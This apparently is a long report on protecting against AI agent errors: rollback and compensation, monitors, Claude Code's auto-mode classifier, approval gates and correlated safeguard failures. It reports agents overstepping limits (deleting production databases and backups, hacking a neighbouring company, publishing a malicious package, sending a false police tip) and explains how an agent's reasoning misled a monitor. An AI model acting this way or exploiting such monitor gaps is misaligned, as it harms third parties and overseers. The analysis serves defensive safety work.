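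In a comparison of ways to recover from a failed step, Cordon restored a state from which work could continue in all 15 trials. Restoring files with Git succeeded in none, because it left behind new files that Git was not tracking. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 but missed a change to file permissions. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that Git also does not restore running programs, so they may continue from a state that no longer matches the files. DeltaBox therefore saves both the files and the state of running programs. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment but keeps a memory of the failed attempt, which the agent can use when it tries again.

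Copies don't help once an agent has booked a flight with an airline. *SagaLLM* (2025) instead pairs each step with a compensating transaction that cancels its effect. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a log of the agent's tool calls and a list of pairs such as "book flight" and "cancel flight". If the agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, even after retrying and trying alternatives, RAC works backwards through the log and cancels both bookings. On complex problems, it was 1.5 to 8 times better in time and token use than methods that rely on a language model to plan the recovery. But if RAC finds no matching action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which is risky because tools without an undo are often the ones that do lasting harm.

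Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, tested what happens to messages when a task fails. They tested each method on 500 emails that should not have gone out. Compensation, which tries to undo an action with a later step, let 400 through because an email cannot be unsent. Restoring a checkpoint let 200 through. Atomix held every message until the task was complete and let none through. However, 300 got out when the researchers deliberately gave the email tool the wrong label, so this protection depends on someone correctly identifying the irreversible tools.

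Most of these systems start undoing changes when a step fails, but a mis-specified instruction often produces no failure. All 60 refunds of $40 would go through normally, and Atomix would mark the task as complete. Mohammadi and colleagues leave whether an action makes sense to a separate check, which operators can add before the final step. Like the manager, that check needs access to the $4 delivery charge to catch the error. Otherwise the retailer has to rely on somebody noticing the error while the changes are still reversible.

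Before an agent acts, *POLAR* (2026) searches for a sequence of tool calls that would restore the original state afterward, and shows it to the approver. An approver who sees that no such sequence exists has good reason to examine the action more closely.

### How often recovery works

Agents are much worse at recovering from failures than at routine work. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested cases in which an outside service carried out a request but its confirmation got lost. Two small open models completed 83.5 per cent of tasks when nothing went wrong, but when the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7 per cent of the tasks they could otherwise do. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a commercial model, recovered 21 per cent of the time when it simply tried again, and in 66 per cent of all its trials it repeated an action that had already taken effect. At the retailer, repeating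 an action in this way would mean paying the same refund twice.

A service can recognise and ignore a repeated request if each request carries a unique key. Gemini and a second commercial model recovered in 33 per cent of cases when only some services did this, and in 97 per cent when all of them did. In four workflows where a fault interrupted a half-finished operation, retrying never worked, with or without keys, and checking the current state first worked in 26 per cent of cases. These tests concern technical faults, not wrong instructions, but an agent cleaning up after a wrong instruction can meet the same faults.

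Reports from real use are no more encouraging. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 public reports in which people had relied on a recovery feature in an agent product. The run recovered fully in 19, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10. Undo features led to a full recovery in one of 15 reports, and resuming from a checkpoint did so in one of 27. Some features worked as designed and still did damage. A user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes as well. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents.

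Like the accident collections, these reports are mostly complaints, so their figures are not failure rates. Little research is available for comparison. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery from corrupted data succeeded. Hapuarachchi also found no agent product that could compensate for an action in an outside system, though several research prototypes can.

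Activity logs had the best record in Hapuarachchi's collection, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures. The logs let people work out what the agent had done and repair the damage themselves, since a log can't restore anything on its own.

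## What do independent monitors catch?

An activity log helps only if somebody reads it in time. The retailer's staff probably wouldn't read the agent's log on an ordinary day, so the 60 refunds of $40 could go unnoticed until the monthly accounts. A monitor can check the log as it grows and raise an alarm if necessary, or check each action before it runs and block it if necessary.

### Rules, classifiers and people

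A rule-based monitor compares the agent's activity with fixed conditions, such as more than 20 deletions in an hour or any connection to an address outside the company. It can check every action with little compute, but its author has to foresee what to look for. A model-based classifier uses an AI model to judge whether an action fits the task. If it receives the order records, it may flag a $40 refund on a $4 charge even without a rule for that. It will also miss some harmful actions and flag some harmless ones. A human reviewer may know things that aren't in any record, such as a colleague's plans for Monday, but people read slowly and get tired.

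Different kinds of monitor can work in sequence. When Anthropic widened its search for intrusions to 481 million transcripts, a first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed only those, about 2 per cent of the total.

A monitor that blocks actions has to decide quickly, because the agent waits for each answer. An offline monitor reads the logs afterwards, so it has time to consider the whole run but can't prevent what has already happened. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so only a block beforehand would have helped. Claude Mythos 5 settled on its malicious package at about action 67 and published it at about action 1,400, in a run that lasted many hours. A live alarm could have prevented the publication even if a person had taken an hour to respond.

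Some harm also looks normal in a log. Anthropic points out that when hidden instructions lead an agent to send data out through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. A mistaken instruction can leave the same kind of record, as it would for the 60 refunds.

### Four lines of independence

A monitor adds little protection if whatever misled the agent also misleads the monitor. An operator can separate the two in four ways:

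| Line of independence | At the retailer | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Different information | The monitor looks up the delivery charge itself | It knows only what the agent found or wrote |
| A separately written statement of scope | The finance manager sets out what refunds are for | It treats the employee's typing error as permission |
| A different model | Another model judges the refunds | It may share the agent's blind spots |
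| Infrastructure the agent cannot alter | The monitor runs on a separate machine, under a separate login | The agent may switch it off or edit its records |

To catch a mis-specified instruction, a monitor most needs a separate statement of scope. A monitor that relies on the user's message to determine what is allowed will not catch a mistake in that message. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to give the monitor the scope of the exercise, run the monitor continuously over the model's thinking, actions and network activity, and end any run that goes out of scope.

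If whoever wrote the scope shares the false belief behind the prompt, the monitor may be built on it too. But a monitor can also check whether the belief is true. Anthropic thought its hacking tests had no internet access, so a simple rule on the network equipment, outside the model's reach, could have raised an alarm at any successful outside connection. Mythos 5 made one at about action 30, before it had chosen its plan.

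### Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode as a preview in March, and it became the default for new sessions on several plans in August.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and file changes outside the project folder. It does not check tools that only read or search, or edits inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control. Auto mode also suspends any standing permission broad enough to run arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the classifier.

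The classifier in that account runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the case and can overrule it. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results because they might contain hidden instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

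Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The often-quoted catch rate of roughly 83 per cent comes from the 52 overeager actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. The set contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

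In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

The test therefore measures protection against an agent that exceeds its instruction. This protection also helps when an instruction is vague. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the user never named that job. But "Wipe the disk on server 14" specifies both the action and the machine, so the classifier would have good reason to treat it as authorised.

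Later changes may help with some explicit mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier has "hard deny" rules, which apply even when the user requests the action. By default they cover sending code or secrets to outsiders, and an organisation can add its own, such as a ban on wiping any server on a standing list. A model still applies these rules, so they are less dependable than a database permission. The classifier also checks whether a code upload is going to a public destination. This could catch the mistake of an engineer who tells an agent to save the customer list in "the shared project" without realising that anyone can read it.

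### The classifier against human reviewers

The same August post compares auto mode with people. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with session length.

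The testers worked in a practice environment, had nothing of their own to lose, and did not know the study was about the prompts. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, whose only task was to judge requests, did better even with a conventional prompt. An engineer guarding a live database might do better still. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

Adding a tester to auto mode would have helped little. Testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

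Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the tasks may have differed between the two groups. The measure also excludes harm that the user explicitly requested, such as the loss of server 14.

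The classifier seems to work better when it has more information about the environment. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more details about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent across the attacks Apollo had shared and another set it had withheld.

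### Blocking one action or ending the task

When Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which can then look for a safer way to do the task. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode passes the decision to the user. If no user is present, the program ends.

This approach works less well with a very persistent agent. In a limited number of replays of the intrusions, Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after it was blocked. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

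The classifier that Anthropic announced on 31 August 2026 responds more strongly. If it flags a model for aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining internet access, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built it for evaluations, where losing a run matters little compared with an intrusion into somebody else's system. The retailer would not want every doubtful command to stop its nightly stock update, but it might want this response to any attempt to delete a backup.

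In September Anthropic reported that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the intrusions, but it gave no detection or false alarm rate. It developed these monitors after learning of the first three intrusions, so success on those cases is weak evidence that the monitors would catch an unfamiliar one.

A monitor can also catch harmful behaviour without being useful. Anthropic ran three of the intrusion transcripts through the classifiers that normally block its released models from hacking. The classifiers would have stopped all three runs at the instructions, because the instructions asked for hacking. They can't distinguish a permitted attack from a forbidden one, so Anthropic leaves them off in these tests.

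### Eight true alarms among a hundred false ones

Harmful actions are rare, so even a small false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are harmful. A monitor detects 83 per cent of harmful actions and, as an assumption, raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless ones:

```
True alarms:     10 × 0.83 =  8.3
False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
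```

Only about one alarm in 13 is true. If a person needs five minutes to examine each, the 108 alarms take nine hours. The rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode give different results for the same 10,000 actions:

| Monitor | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed 1% false alarm rate | 8.3 | 100 | 1 in 13 |
| Auto mode, both stages | 8.3 | 40 | 1 in 6 |
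| Auto mode, first stage alone | 9.3 | 849 | 1 in 92 |

The second stage misses one more harmful action but prevents about 800 false alarms. If only one of the 10,000 actions were harmful, the full system would still raise 40 false alarms and, on average, less than one true alarm.

A count of blocks doesn't show how much harm a monitor prevents, because monitors also block harmless actions. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a block, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But if the false alarm rate were 0.4 per cent and errors were independent, a session of 25 harmless actions would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one block (1 − 0.996²⁵ ≈ 0.095).

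People who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss the true ones. This may have happened at Anthropic in a related process, where it vets the tasks and environments used to train its models. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. By spring 2026, problems were appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them. Anthropic does not say that overload caused the wrong dismissals. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

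An operator can reduce human reviewers' workload by sending them only the alarms about actions that are hard to undo. For other alarms, the monitor can block the action and let the agent try another way.

### When the agent's reasoning sways the monitor

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. In its September assessment, Anthropic ran an offline monitor on the intrusion transcripts. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged suspicious actions, and a second filter checked the flags. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. The monitor flagged about 50 per cent after Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, tool calls and tool results.

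Using a different model did not prevent this error, but fresh copies of Mythos 5 itself had recognised most of the tool results as real when they saw each one alone. This suggests that what a monitor is shown can matter more than which model is used.

Removing the reasoning would have made the monitor worse in another case. The monitor flagged the unreleased research model's intrusion only because the model's reasoning described the harm. It flagged none of the tool calls or results, perhaps because they did not make the harm clear.

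These results support checking each run twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without, and raising an alarm if either check finds a problem. Anthropic likewise describes blocking actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary. Using both checks produces more false alarms than using one, possibly as many as the two checks' totals added together.

Auto mode's classifier never receives the agent's reasoning, but its results on the same intrusions were also uneven. Anthropic calculated that the classifier would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's and only 7 per cent of the research model's. The research model's run looked much like an ordinary hacking exercise, and Anthropic had instructed the classifier not to block intended exercise activity. A list of permitted machines would have given the classifier a clearer test, because the list would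 not have included the neighbouring systems that the model attacked.

Leaving out tool results also makes mis-specified instructions harder to catch. If the agent finds customers connected to server 14, a monitor like auto mode doesn't receive that result. The monitor could instead look up the server's status itself through a read-only connection to the company's records. It would then have the evidence even if the agent had never checked, without having to read the web pages or emails the agent had opened.

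### Harm found months later

Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can estimate how often a common problem occurs, but it easily misses a single serious case. A reviewer who reads a random 5 per cent of runs has a 95 per cent chance of missing the only harmful one.

Anthropic did not find the January intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 until August, while gathering transcripts for METR. Its July search had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from runs with internet access. The other three intrusions, the earliest from April according to Android Authority, had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, so an alarm during the first might have prevented the others, unless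 all four were running at once.

Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the company discovered it on 28 September, shut down the automated test and added a validation step for future tests. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, though Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's report says 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

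Delays this long can exceed the time backups are kept. On Railway's schedule, at most one clean monthly backup would remain if an error were found after 72 days, and none if it were found after seven months.

A rule that reported every form an agent submitted to an outside website could have flagged the police tip within minutes. But an agent that tries out tasks on random web pages may submit hundreds of harmless searches, so someone would still have had to find the tip among them.

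## Which combinations of layers catch what one layer misses?

A tool that could only open and read web pages would have prevented the false police tip, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the database from a terminal. The table below shows how seven layers would have handled five real cases, one for each kind of specification error. "Stops" means the layer would probably have prevented the harm, "limits" means it would have reduced the harm or caught it some of the time, and "misses" means it would probably have made no difference.

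| Layer | False claim: Mythos 5's malicious package | Missing boundary: the research model's break-in | Gap in prohibitions: the police tip | Wrong target: DataTalks.Club | Goal too broad for the access: PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better wording | Limits | Limits | Limits | Misses | Misses |
| Scoped credential | Misses | Misses | Misses | Stops | Stops |
| Network control | Stops | Stops | Stops | Misses | Misses |
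| Fixed rule on actions | Misses | Misses | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Approval gate | Misses | Misses | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Reversible actions | Limits | Misses | Misses | Limits | Limits |
| Monitor | Limits | Misses | Limits | Limits | Limits |

Most of these marks are inferences from how the harm happened, because few of the layers were in place at the time. PocketOS fits its column only loosely. Jer Crane never published the wording of the task, but the agent plainly had far more access than it needed.

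Better wording would have helped in the three cases at Anthropic. In reruns, a reminder of the scope usually stopped Mythos 5, and permission to give up stopped the research model. A ban on invented tips would have covered the police form. At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the owners could not have warned their agents about facts they didn't know themselves.

Scoped credentials and network controls catch different failures. A token for the new website alone would have kept the DataTalks.Club agent away from the live course platform, and a token for staging alone would have protected PocketOS. Scoped credentials would not have stopped the three Anthropic cases, because those agents didn't need credentials from their operators. Mythos 5 opened its own account on the package registry, the research model exploited weaknesses in its victim's system, and anyone can fill in the police form. A closed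 network would have stopped all three, but an allowlist would probably have included the hosting services to which the two company agents sent their commands.

Whether a fixed rule on actions works depends on where the operator puts it. Deletion protection on the database would have stopped the DataTalks.Club accident, and a similar rule inside Railway would have protected PocketOS, but a rule on the code editor's tools would not have covered commands run in the terminal. An allowlist of tools would not have stopped either attack, because hacking exercises need a general shell and the list would have had to include it.

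An approver at Anthropic would have believed, like everyone else there, that the network was closed. In the other three cases, an attentive approver could have noticed the invented witness, the live site on the list of things to destroy, or the request to delete a volume. Reversal worked for the two databases but came too late for the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package before the registry removed it. Nobody could undo a break-in or retract a tip that the police had already received.

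The marks for the monitor are the least certain. Anthropic calculated that auto mode would have denied most of Mythos 5's actions but very few of the research model's. Auto mode might have blocked the two large deletions, though it had no information showing that the DataTalks.Club state file covered a live site.

### Pairs that cover each other, and pairs that don't

In each of the five cases, a network control or a scoped credential would have stopped the harm, but neither would have stopped it in all five. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a network control can block services that don't require a credential, such as a public form, while a scoped credential limits what the agent can do on services it has to reach.

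Both miss an error inside the permitted scope, such as the retailer's $40 refunds. Catching those takes a check against the delivery charge.

Approval and reversal also work well together. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a design for coding agents whose users may leave the target or scope of a request unclear. A command's effects become permanent only after an approver accepts them, and the system can roll them back using a snapshot. The approver can therefore judge a command by its effects as well as its name. The design assumes the approver, the snapshot and the container are trustworthy, so it offers no protection if one of them fails.

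Other combinations fail together because their layers depend on the same thing. An approver, a generated policy and a monitor will all accept the wrong refund if they all rely on the employee's message. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* explains that one deletion removed both PocketOS's live data and its backups because they were on the same volume.

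Chu (2026) claims in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a control on one part of an agent, such as its tools, cannot detect an attack confined to another part, such as its memory. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of the agent and the timescale they concerned. Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, and three of those seven already had documented attacks. Ordinary mistakes can also persist undetected. If an agent saves the false note "staging and production are separate" to its memory, a second check on today's prompt won't find it.

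### The arithmetic of a shared cause

If three layers each miss 10 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of errors, or one in 1,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses come from one shared cause that defeats all three, while the rest are still independent:

```
Shared cause defeats all three:  0.1 × 0.1             = 0.0100
All three miss for other reasons: 0.99 × (0.09/0.99)³  ≈ 0.0007
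Total:                                                 ≈ 0.0107, or 1.07%
```

About 107 errors in 10,000 now get through instead of ten, and the shared cause accounts for 93 per cent of them. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the miss rate only from about 1.07 to 1.01 per cent, while halving the shared cause would lower it to 0.59 per cent without a new layer. *SAGE* (2026) proves in general that extra layers cannot guarantee a joint miss rate below the share due to common causes.

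How much protection extra layers add depends on how often they fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if the failures always coincide, the ten safeguards protect no better than one.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often real layers miss the same dangerous actions. Yang tested a set of 174 text-matching rules and four AI models acting as judges on 1,119 written descriptions of agent actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. The rules alone missed 13.4 per cent of the dangerous actions and one judge missed 10.5 per cent. Only 1.3 per cent got past both, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their errors were independent. For two judges that each missed 10.5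 per cent, independent errors would have let 1.1 per cent past both, but 5.2 per cent got through.

By Yang's measure, any two judges counted as only 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while the rules combined with one judge counted as about two. Using judges from different companies barely helped. A DeepSeek judge paired with an OpenAI judge counted as about 1.3 layers.

This is good evidence for combining different kinds of mechanism, but the rules did well partly because their developers had tuned them on some of the same material. The rules missed 52.9 per cent on actions involving cloud services, which they did not cover. On another team's set of risky commands, the rules and judges were only about halfway to independence. All the layers read only the text of the action. A $40 refund looks harmless there, so the rules and judges would probably let it through.

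### Where shared causes come from

The most damaging shared cause in the cases above was Anthropic's false belief that its test network was closed.

Layers can also fail together because the same person wrote them. Someone who misunderstands a task will write the same misunderstanding into the prompt, the allowlist and the monitor's instructions. Having several authors helps less than one might expect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers independently wrote versions of one program from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. When Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by coding agents, they also found substantial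 shared failure.

Layers can also fail together if the same model drafts the policy, runs the agent and judges its actions, or if they share a configuration file. If one settings file lists both the servers an agent may contact and the commands that need no approval, a single bad edit can weaken both the network restriction and the approval check.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which covers protection systems in physics laboratories, recommends making two safeguards depend on different measurements, technologies, signal paths or power sources. Giving a monitor its own records and login follows the same principle.

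### One approval rule and three models

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) compares a written approval rule with a system that enforces approval outside the model. In that system, a planner drafts an action, a gate checks it against 17 fixed rules, an executor runs it only if the gate approves it, and an auditor reviews the records. Each approval covers the exact contents of the file to be run and works only once.

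To test the written rule, Jing instructed Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to seek explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged the same 150 cases five times, and 2,164 of the 2,250 calls returned a decision that Jing could read. The models permitted 78.1 per cent of openly dangerous operations and 94.7 per cent of attempts to disguise one.

They were also inconsistent. Jing used the setting that should make a model's answers most repeatable, yet the five judgements of a case agreed only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of the time, depending on the model. An operator who tested each case once could easily have seen a good answer that the model did not give consistently.

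But the 78.1 and 94.7 per cent figures understate how well the written rule would work with a person present. Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would approve its own request. The instruction told the models to ask, so a model could obey it and still count as a failure. GPT-6 Astra asked in 32.7 per cent of all its calls and never refused outright, so Jing recorded it as permitting every dangerous operation. A careful human approver might have turned down many of those requests, but would have been interrupted often. DeepSeek's model also asked about harmless tasks 62.7 per cent of the time.

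The main comparison uses the same way of counting:

| System | Disguised dangerous actions permitted | Harmless tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, written rule only | 89.8% (53 of 59) | 3.3% (1 of 30) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, written rule only | 94.9% (56 of 59) | 0% (0 of 30) |
| GPT-6 Astra, written rule only | 100% (59 of 59) | 0% (0 of 30) |
| Enforced system, no sandbox | 30.8% (36 of 117) | 0% (0 of 54) |
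| Enforced system with sandbox | 7.7% (9 of 117) | 11.1% (6 of 54) |

The enforced system was evidently safer and somewhat less useful. The models judged a smaller sample than the enforced system did, so the table shows the direction of the difference more reliably than its size.

The last row comes from a behavioural model, a program that predicts what the sandbox would do, not from live runs. Jing then ran 94 of the disguised commands in the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five took effect, or 7.6 per cent. The closeness to 7.7 per cent is a coincidence, because the behavioural model predicted 3.0 per cent for those same 66 commands, and none of the five commands it predicted would succeed was among the five that did. The 11.1 per cent is a corrected figure. The behavioural model had refused 11 harmless tasks, five of them only because it misclassified reading as writing.

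A live test of the sandbox alone is more convincing. Jing ran 88 commands with the sandbox on and again with it off. Turning it off allowed 45 commands that the sandbox had refused, and every command that the sandbox had allowed was still allowed. The live runs also revealed a gap that the behavioural model had missed. The sandbox blocked writing outside the work folder on every disk, but blocked deletion only on the disk that held the folder.

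Disguised commands test security, but an agent that faithfully follows a wrong instruction has little reason to disguise anything. Openly dangerous operations are therefore closer to the case of a mis-specified instruction, and the enforced system with its sandbox still permitted 23.0 per cent of them.

### What changes when a layer is removed

Jing's other clean comparison added a check that a file had not changed since its approval. With the check, the system blocked 90.3 per cent of altered files and misused approvals, up from 61.3 per cent. The check had no effect on disguised commands, so a test that used only those would have made it look useless. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) lists such changes between approval and execution among the reasons that permission prompts fail.

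A layer's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds. Yang formed every possible panel of three from four judges, then added either the rules or the fourth judge to each. Across the four panels, the rules caught 86 dangerous actions that the judges had missed, and the fourth judge caught 22. Yang then gave the rules an extra pack for cloud services, which cut their own miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, but the panels had already caught all the additional dangerous actions it detected.

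These counts treat a judge's request for human review as a miss, as if no reviewer were there. By this measure, one judge missed 9.8 per cent of dangerous actions. It would have missed 1.4 per cent if a reviewer had stopped every action it referred.

"Removing" a layer can mean different things, depending on what happens to the inputs it would have judged. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied a gateway that screens an agent's inputs in stages and sends doubtful ones to an AI classifier. Across 25,000 prompts, switching off the classifier changed 674 decisions if the doubtful inputs counted as allowed, 135 if they stayed unresolved, and 12 if the gateway used its normal fallback, which treats them as malicious.

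They also left the classifier in place but made it always give the same answer. Switching that answer from "malicious" to "harmless" changed only 152 decisions, and all 152 inputs were attacks, so even a perfect classifier in that position could not have beaten a program that always answered "malicious". Most of the protection that a simple removal test would have credited to the classifier came from the gateway blocking whatever was unresolved. For 16 of the 19 layered defences that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined, the parts were measured by removing or isolating them, but only one description fully stated what happened to the inputs.

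All these experiments used attacks or plainly dangerous actions. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* reports that researchers mostly study isolation, access control and network control for coding agents separately, with different assumptions about the threat. The argument that any particular combination protects against honest mistakes therefore relies mainly on reasoning from accidents like those in the table.

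### Do more layers make a system safer?

The psychologist James Reason compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes come from decisions made long before the accident, such as leaving a network open. Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable safeguard with different holes can be worth more than a better one with the same holes.

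The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complex and fast that accidents are bound to happen, and that extra safeguards can increase the risk by adding parts that interact. One of his examples was the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where in 1966 a metal plate installed as a safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

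Agent deployments offer milder examples. The virtual machine that contains Claude Cowork also hides it from customers' security software. The gateway that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş studied differed from its design documents in ten ways, and one of its safety rules never took effect in the main test. Jing's audit log originally lost about 10 per cent of its entries when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31 per cent when eight did. Jing later repaired it.

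In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson criticises the picture of separate barriers failing one by one. She argues that accidents often arise from interactions between parts that each work as designed. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999. The leg sensors gave a brief signal as the legs unfolded, and the software registered this as a landing and shut off the engines too early.

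The data leak from Cowork through an approved address fits this description well because, as Anthropic noted, the sandbox had worked. In a harmless version from Jing's system, the gate approved six ordinary tasks that the sandbox then blocked, because the two had different lists of folders where the agent could write.

There are replies to both critics. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found that organisations could run complex, dangerous operations with few accidents by combining redundancy with constant training. The political scientist Scott Sagan then examined the safety record of US nuclear weapons and found enough near misses to side largely with Perrow. Reason accepted that layers of defence can make a system harder for its own operators to understand. The Swiss cheese model is a picture, not a method of calculation,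 and it doesn't rule out studying interactions. Leveson's approach still needs safeguards. Designers who use it first define what the whole system must never do, then check whether the safeguards together prevent it.

Perrow's objection applies more to some layers than others. A second monitor adds software, alarms and new ways to fail, while removing an access token the agent never needed makes the system simpler. This is a strong reason to start by removing unneeded access, and to add other layers only for harm that is still possible afterwards.

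### Small sets for three kinds of agent

An operator can start with one restriction that works whatever the cause of the error. The next layer should handle mistakes within the permitted scope, and another should use information the instruction's author did not supply.

| Agent | Restriction | Protection inside the scope | Separate information | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A sandbox with the project's files, a short list of servers and no stray credentials | Work on a copy, with backups the agent cannot reach | Another person reviews changes before they go live | A faulty change that passes the tests and the review |
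| Browsing | A tool that reads pages but cannot submit anything, in a browser without the user's logins | Submissions only to named sites, each held until someone approves the exact text | The approver gets the recipient and purpose from a source other than the agent | A false statement that the approver also believes |
| Database | The agent's own login for named tables and operations | A limit on rows changed per task, and backups under another credential | A fixed rule compares each change with other records, such as the price paid | A wrong value that agrees with every record checked |

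These agents need different sets of layers because they can cause different kinds of harm. A browsing agent's worst mistakes are messages that cannot be unsent, so it needs a stricter gate and gains little from backups. A coding agent runs too many commands for a person to approve each one, but it can do most of its work on a copy. A database agent always contacts the same server, so a network control adds little unless the agent also has a shell.

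None of the sets includes a model-based monitor. Adding one makes sense when an agent must have a general shell or an open browser, because fixed rules then cover much less. For a database agent with four narrow tools, the rule that checks the records will usually catch more errors than a monitor would.

### Testing with a deliberate mistake

A layer that has never had to act may not work. The operator can find out by giving the agent a wrong instruction on purpose, in a copy of the system with invented data, and disabling one layer at a time. Suppose that the retailer tells its database agent, "Production is only a copy, so tidy that too," and gets these invented results:

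| Layers switched on | Result |
|---|---|
| All of them | The practice "production" database rejects the login. |
| All except the scoped login | The agent deletes 200 rows, then reaches its limit. |
| All except the scoped login and the row limit | The agent deletes 50,000 rows, and the backup restores 49,400. |

With every layer on, the rejected login would have hidden whether the other two worked. The retailer learns from the last run that the backup is incomplete, instead of finding out during a real accident. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) works in the opposite direction, starting with an unprotected system, adding one family of defences at a time, and then combining them.

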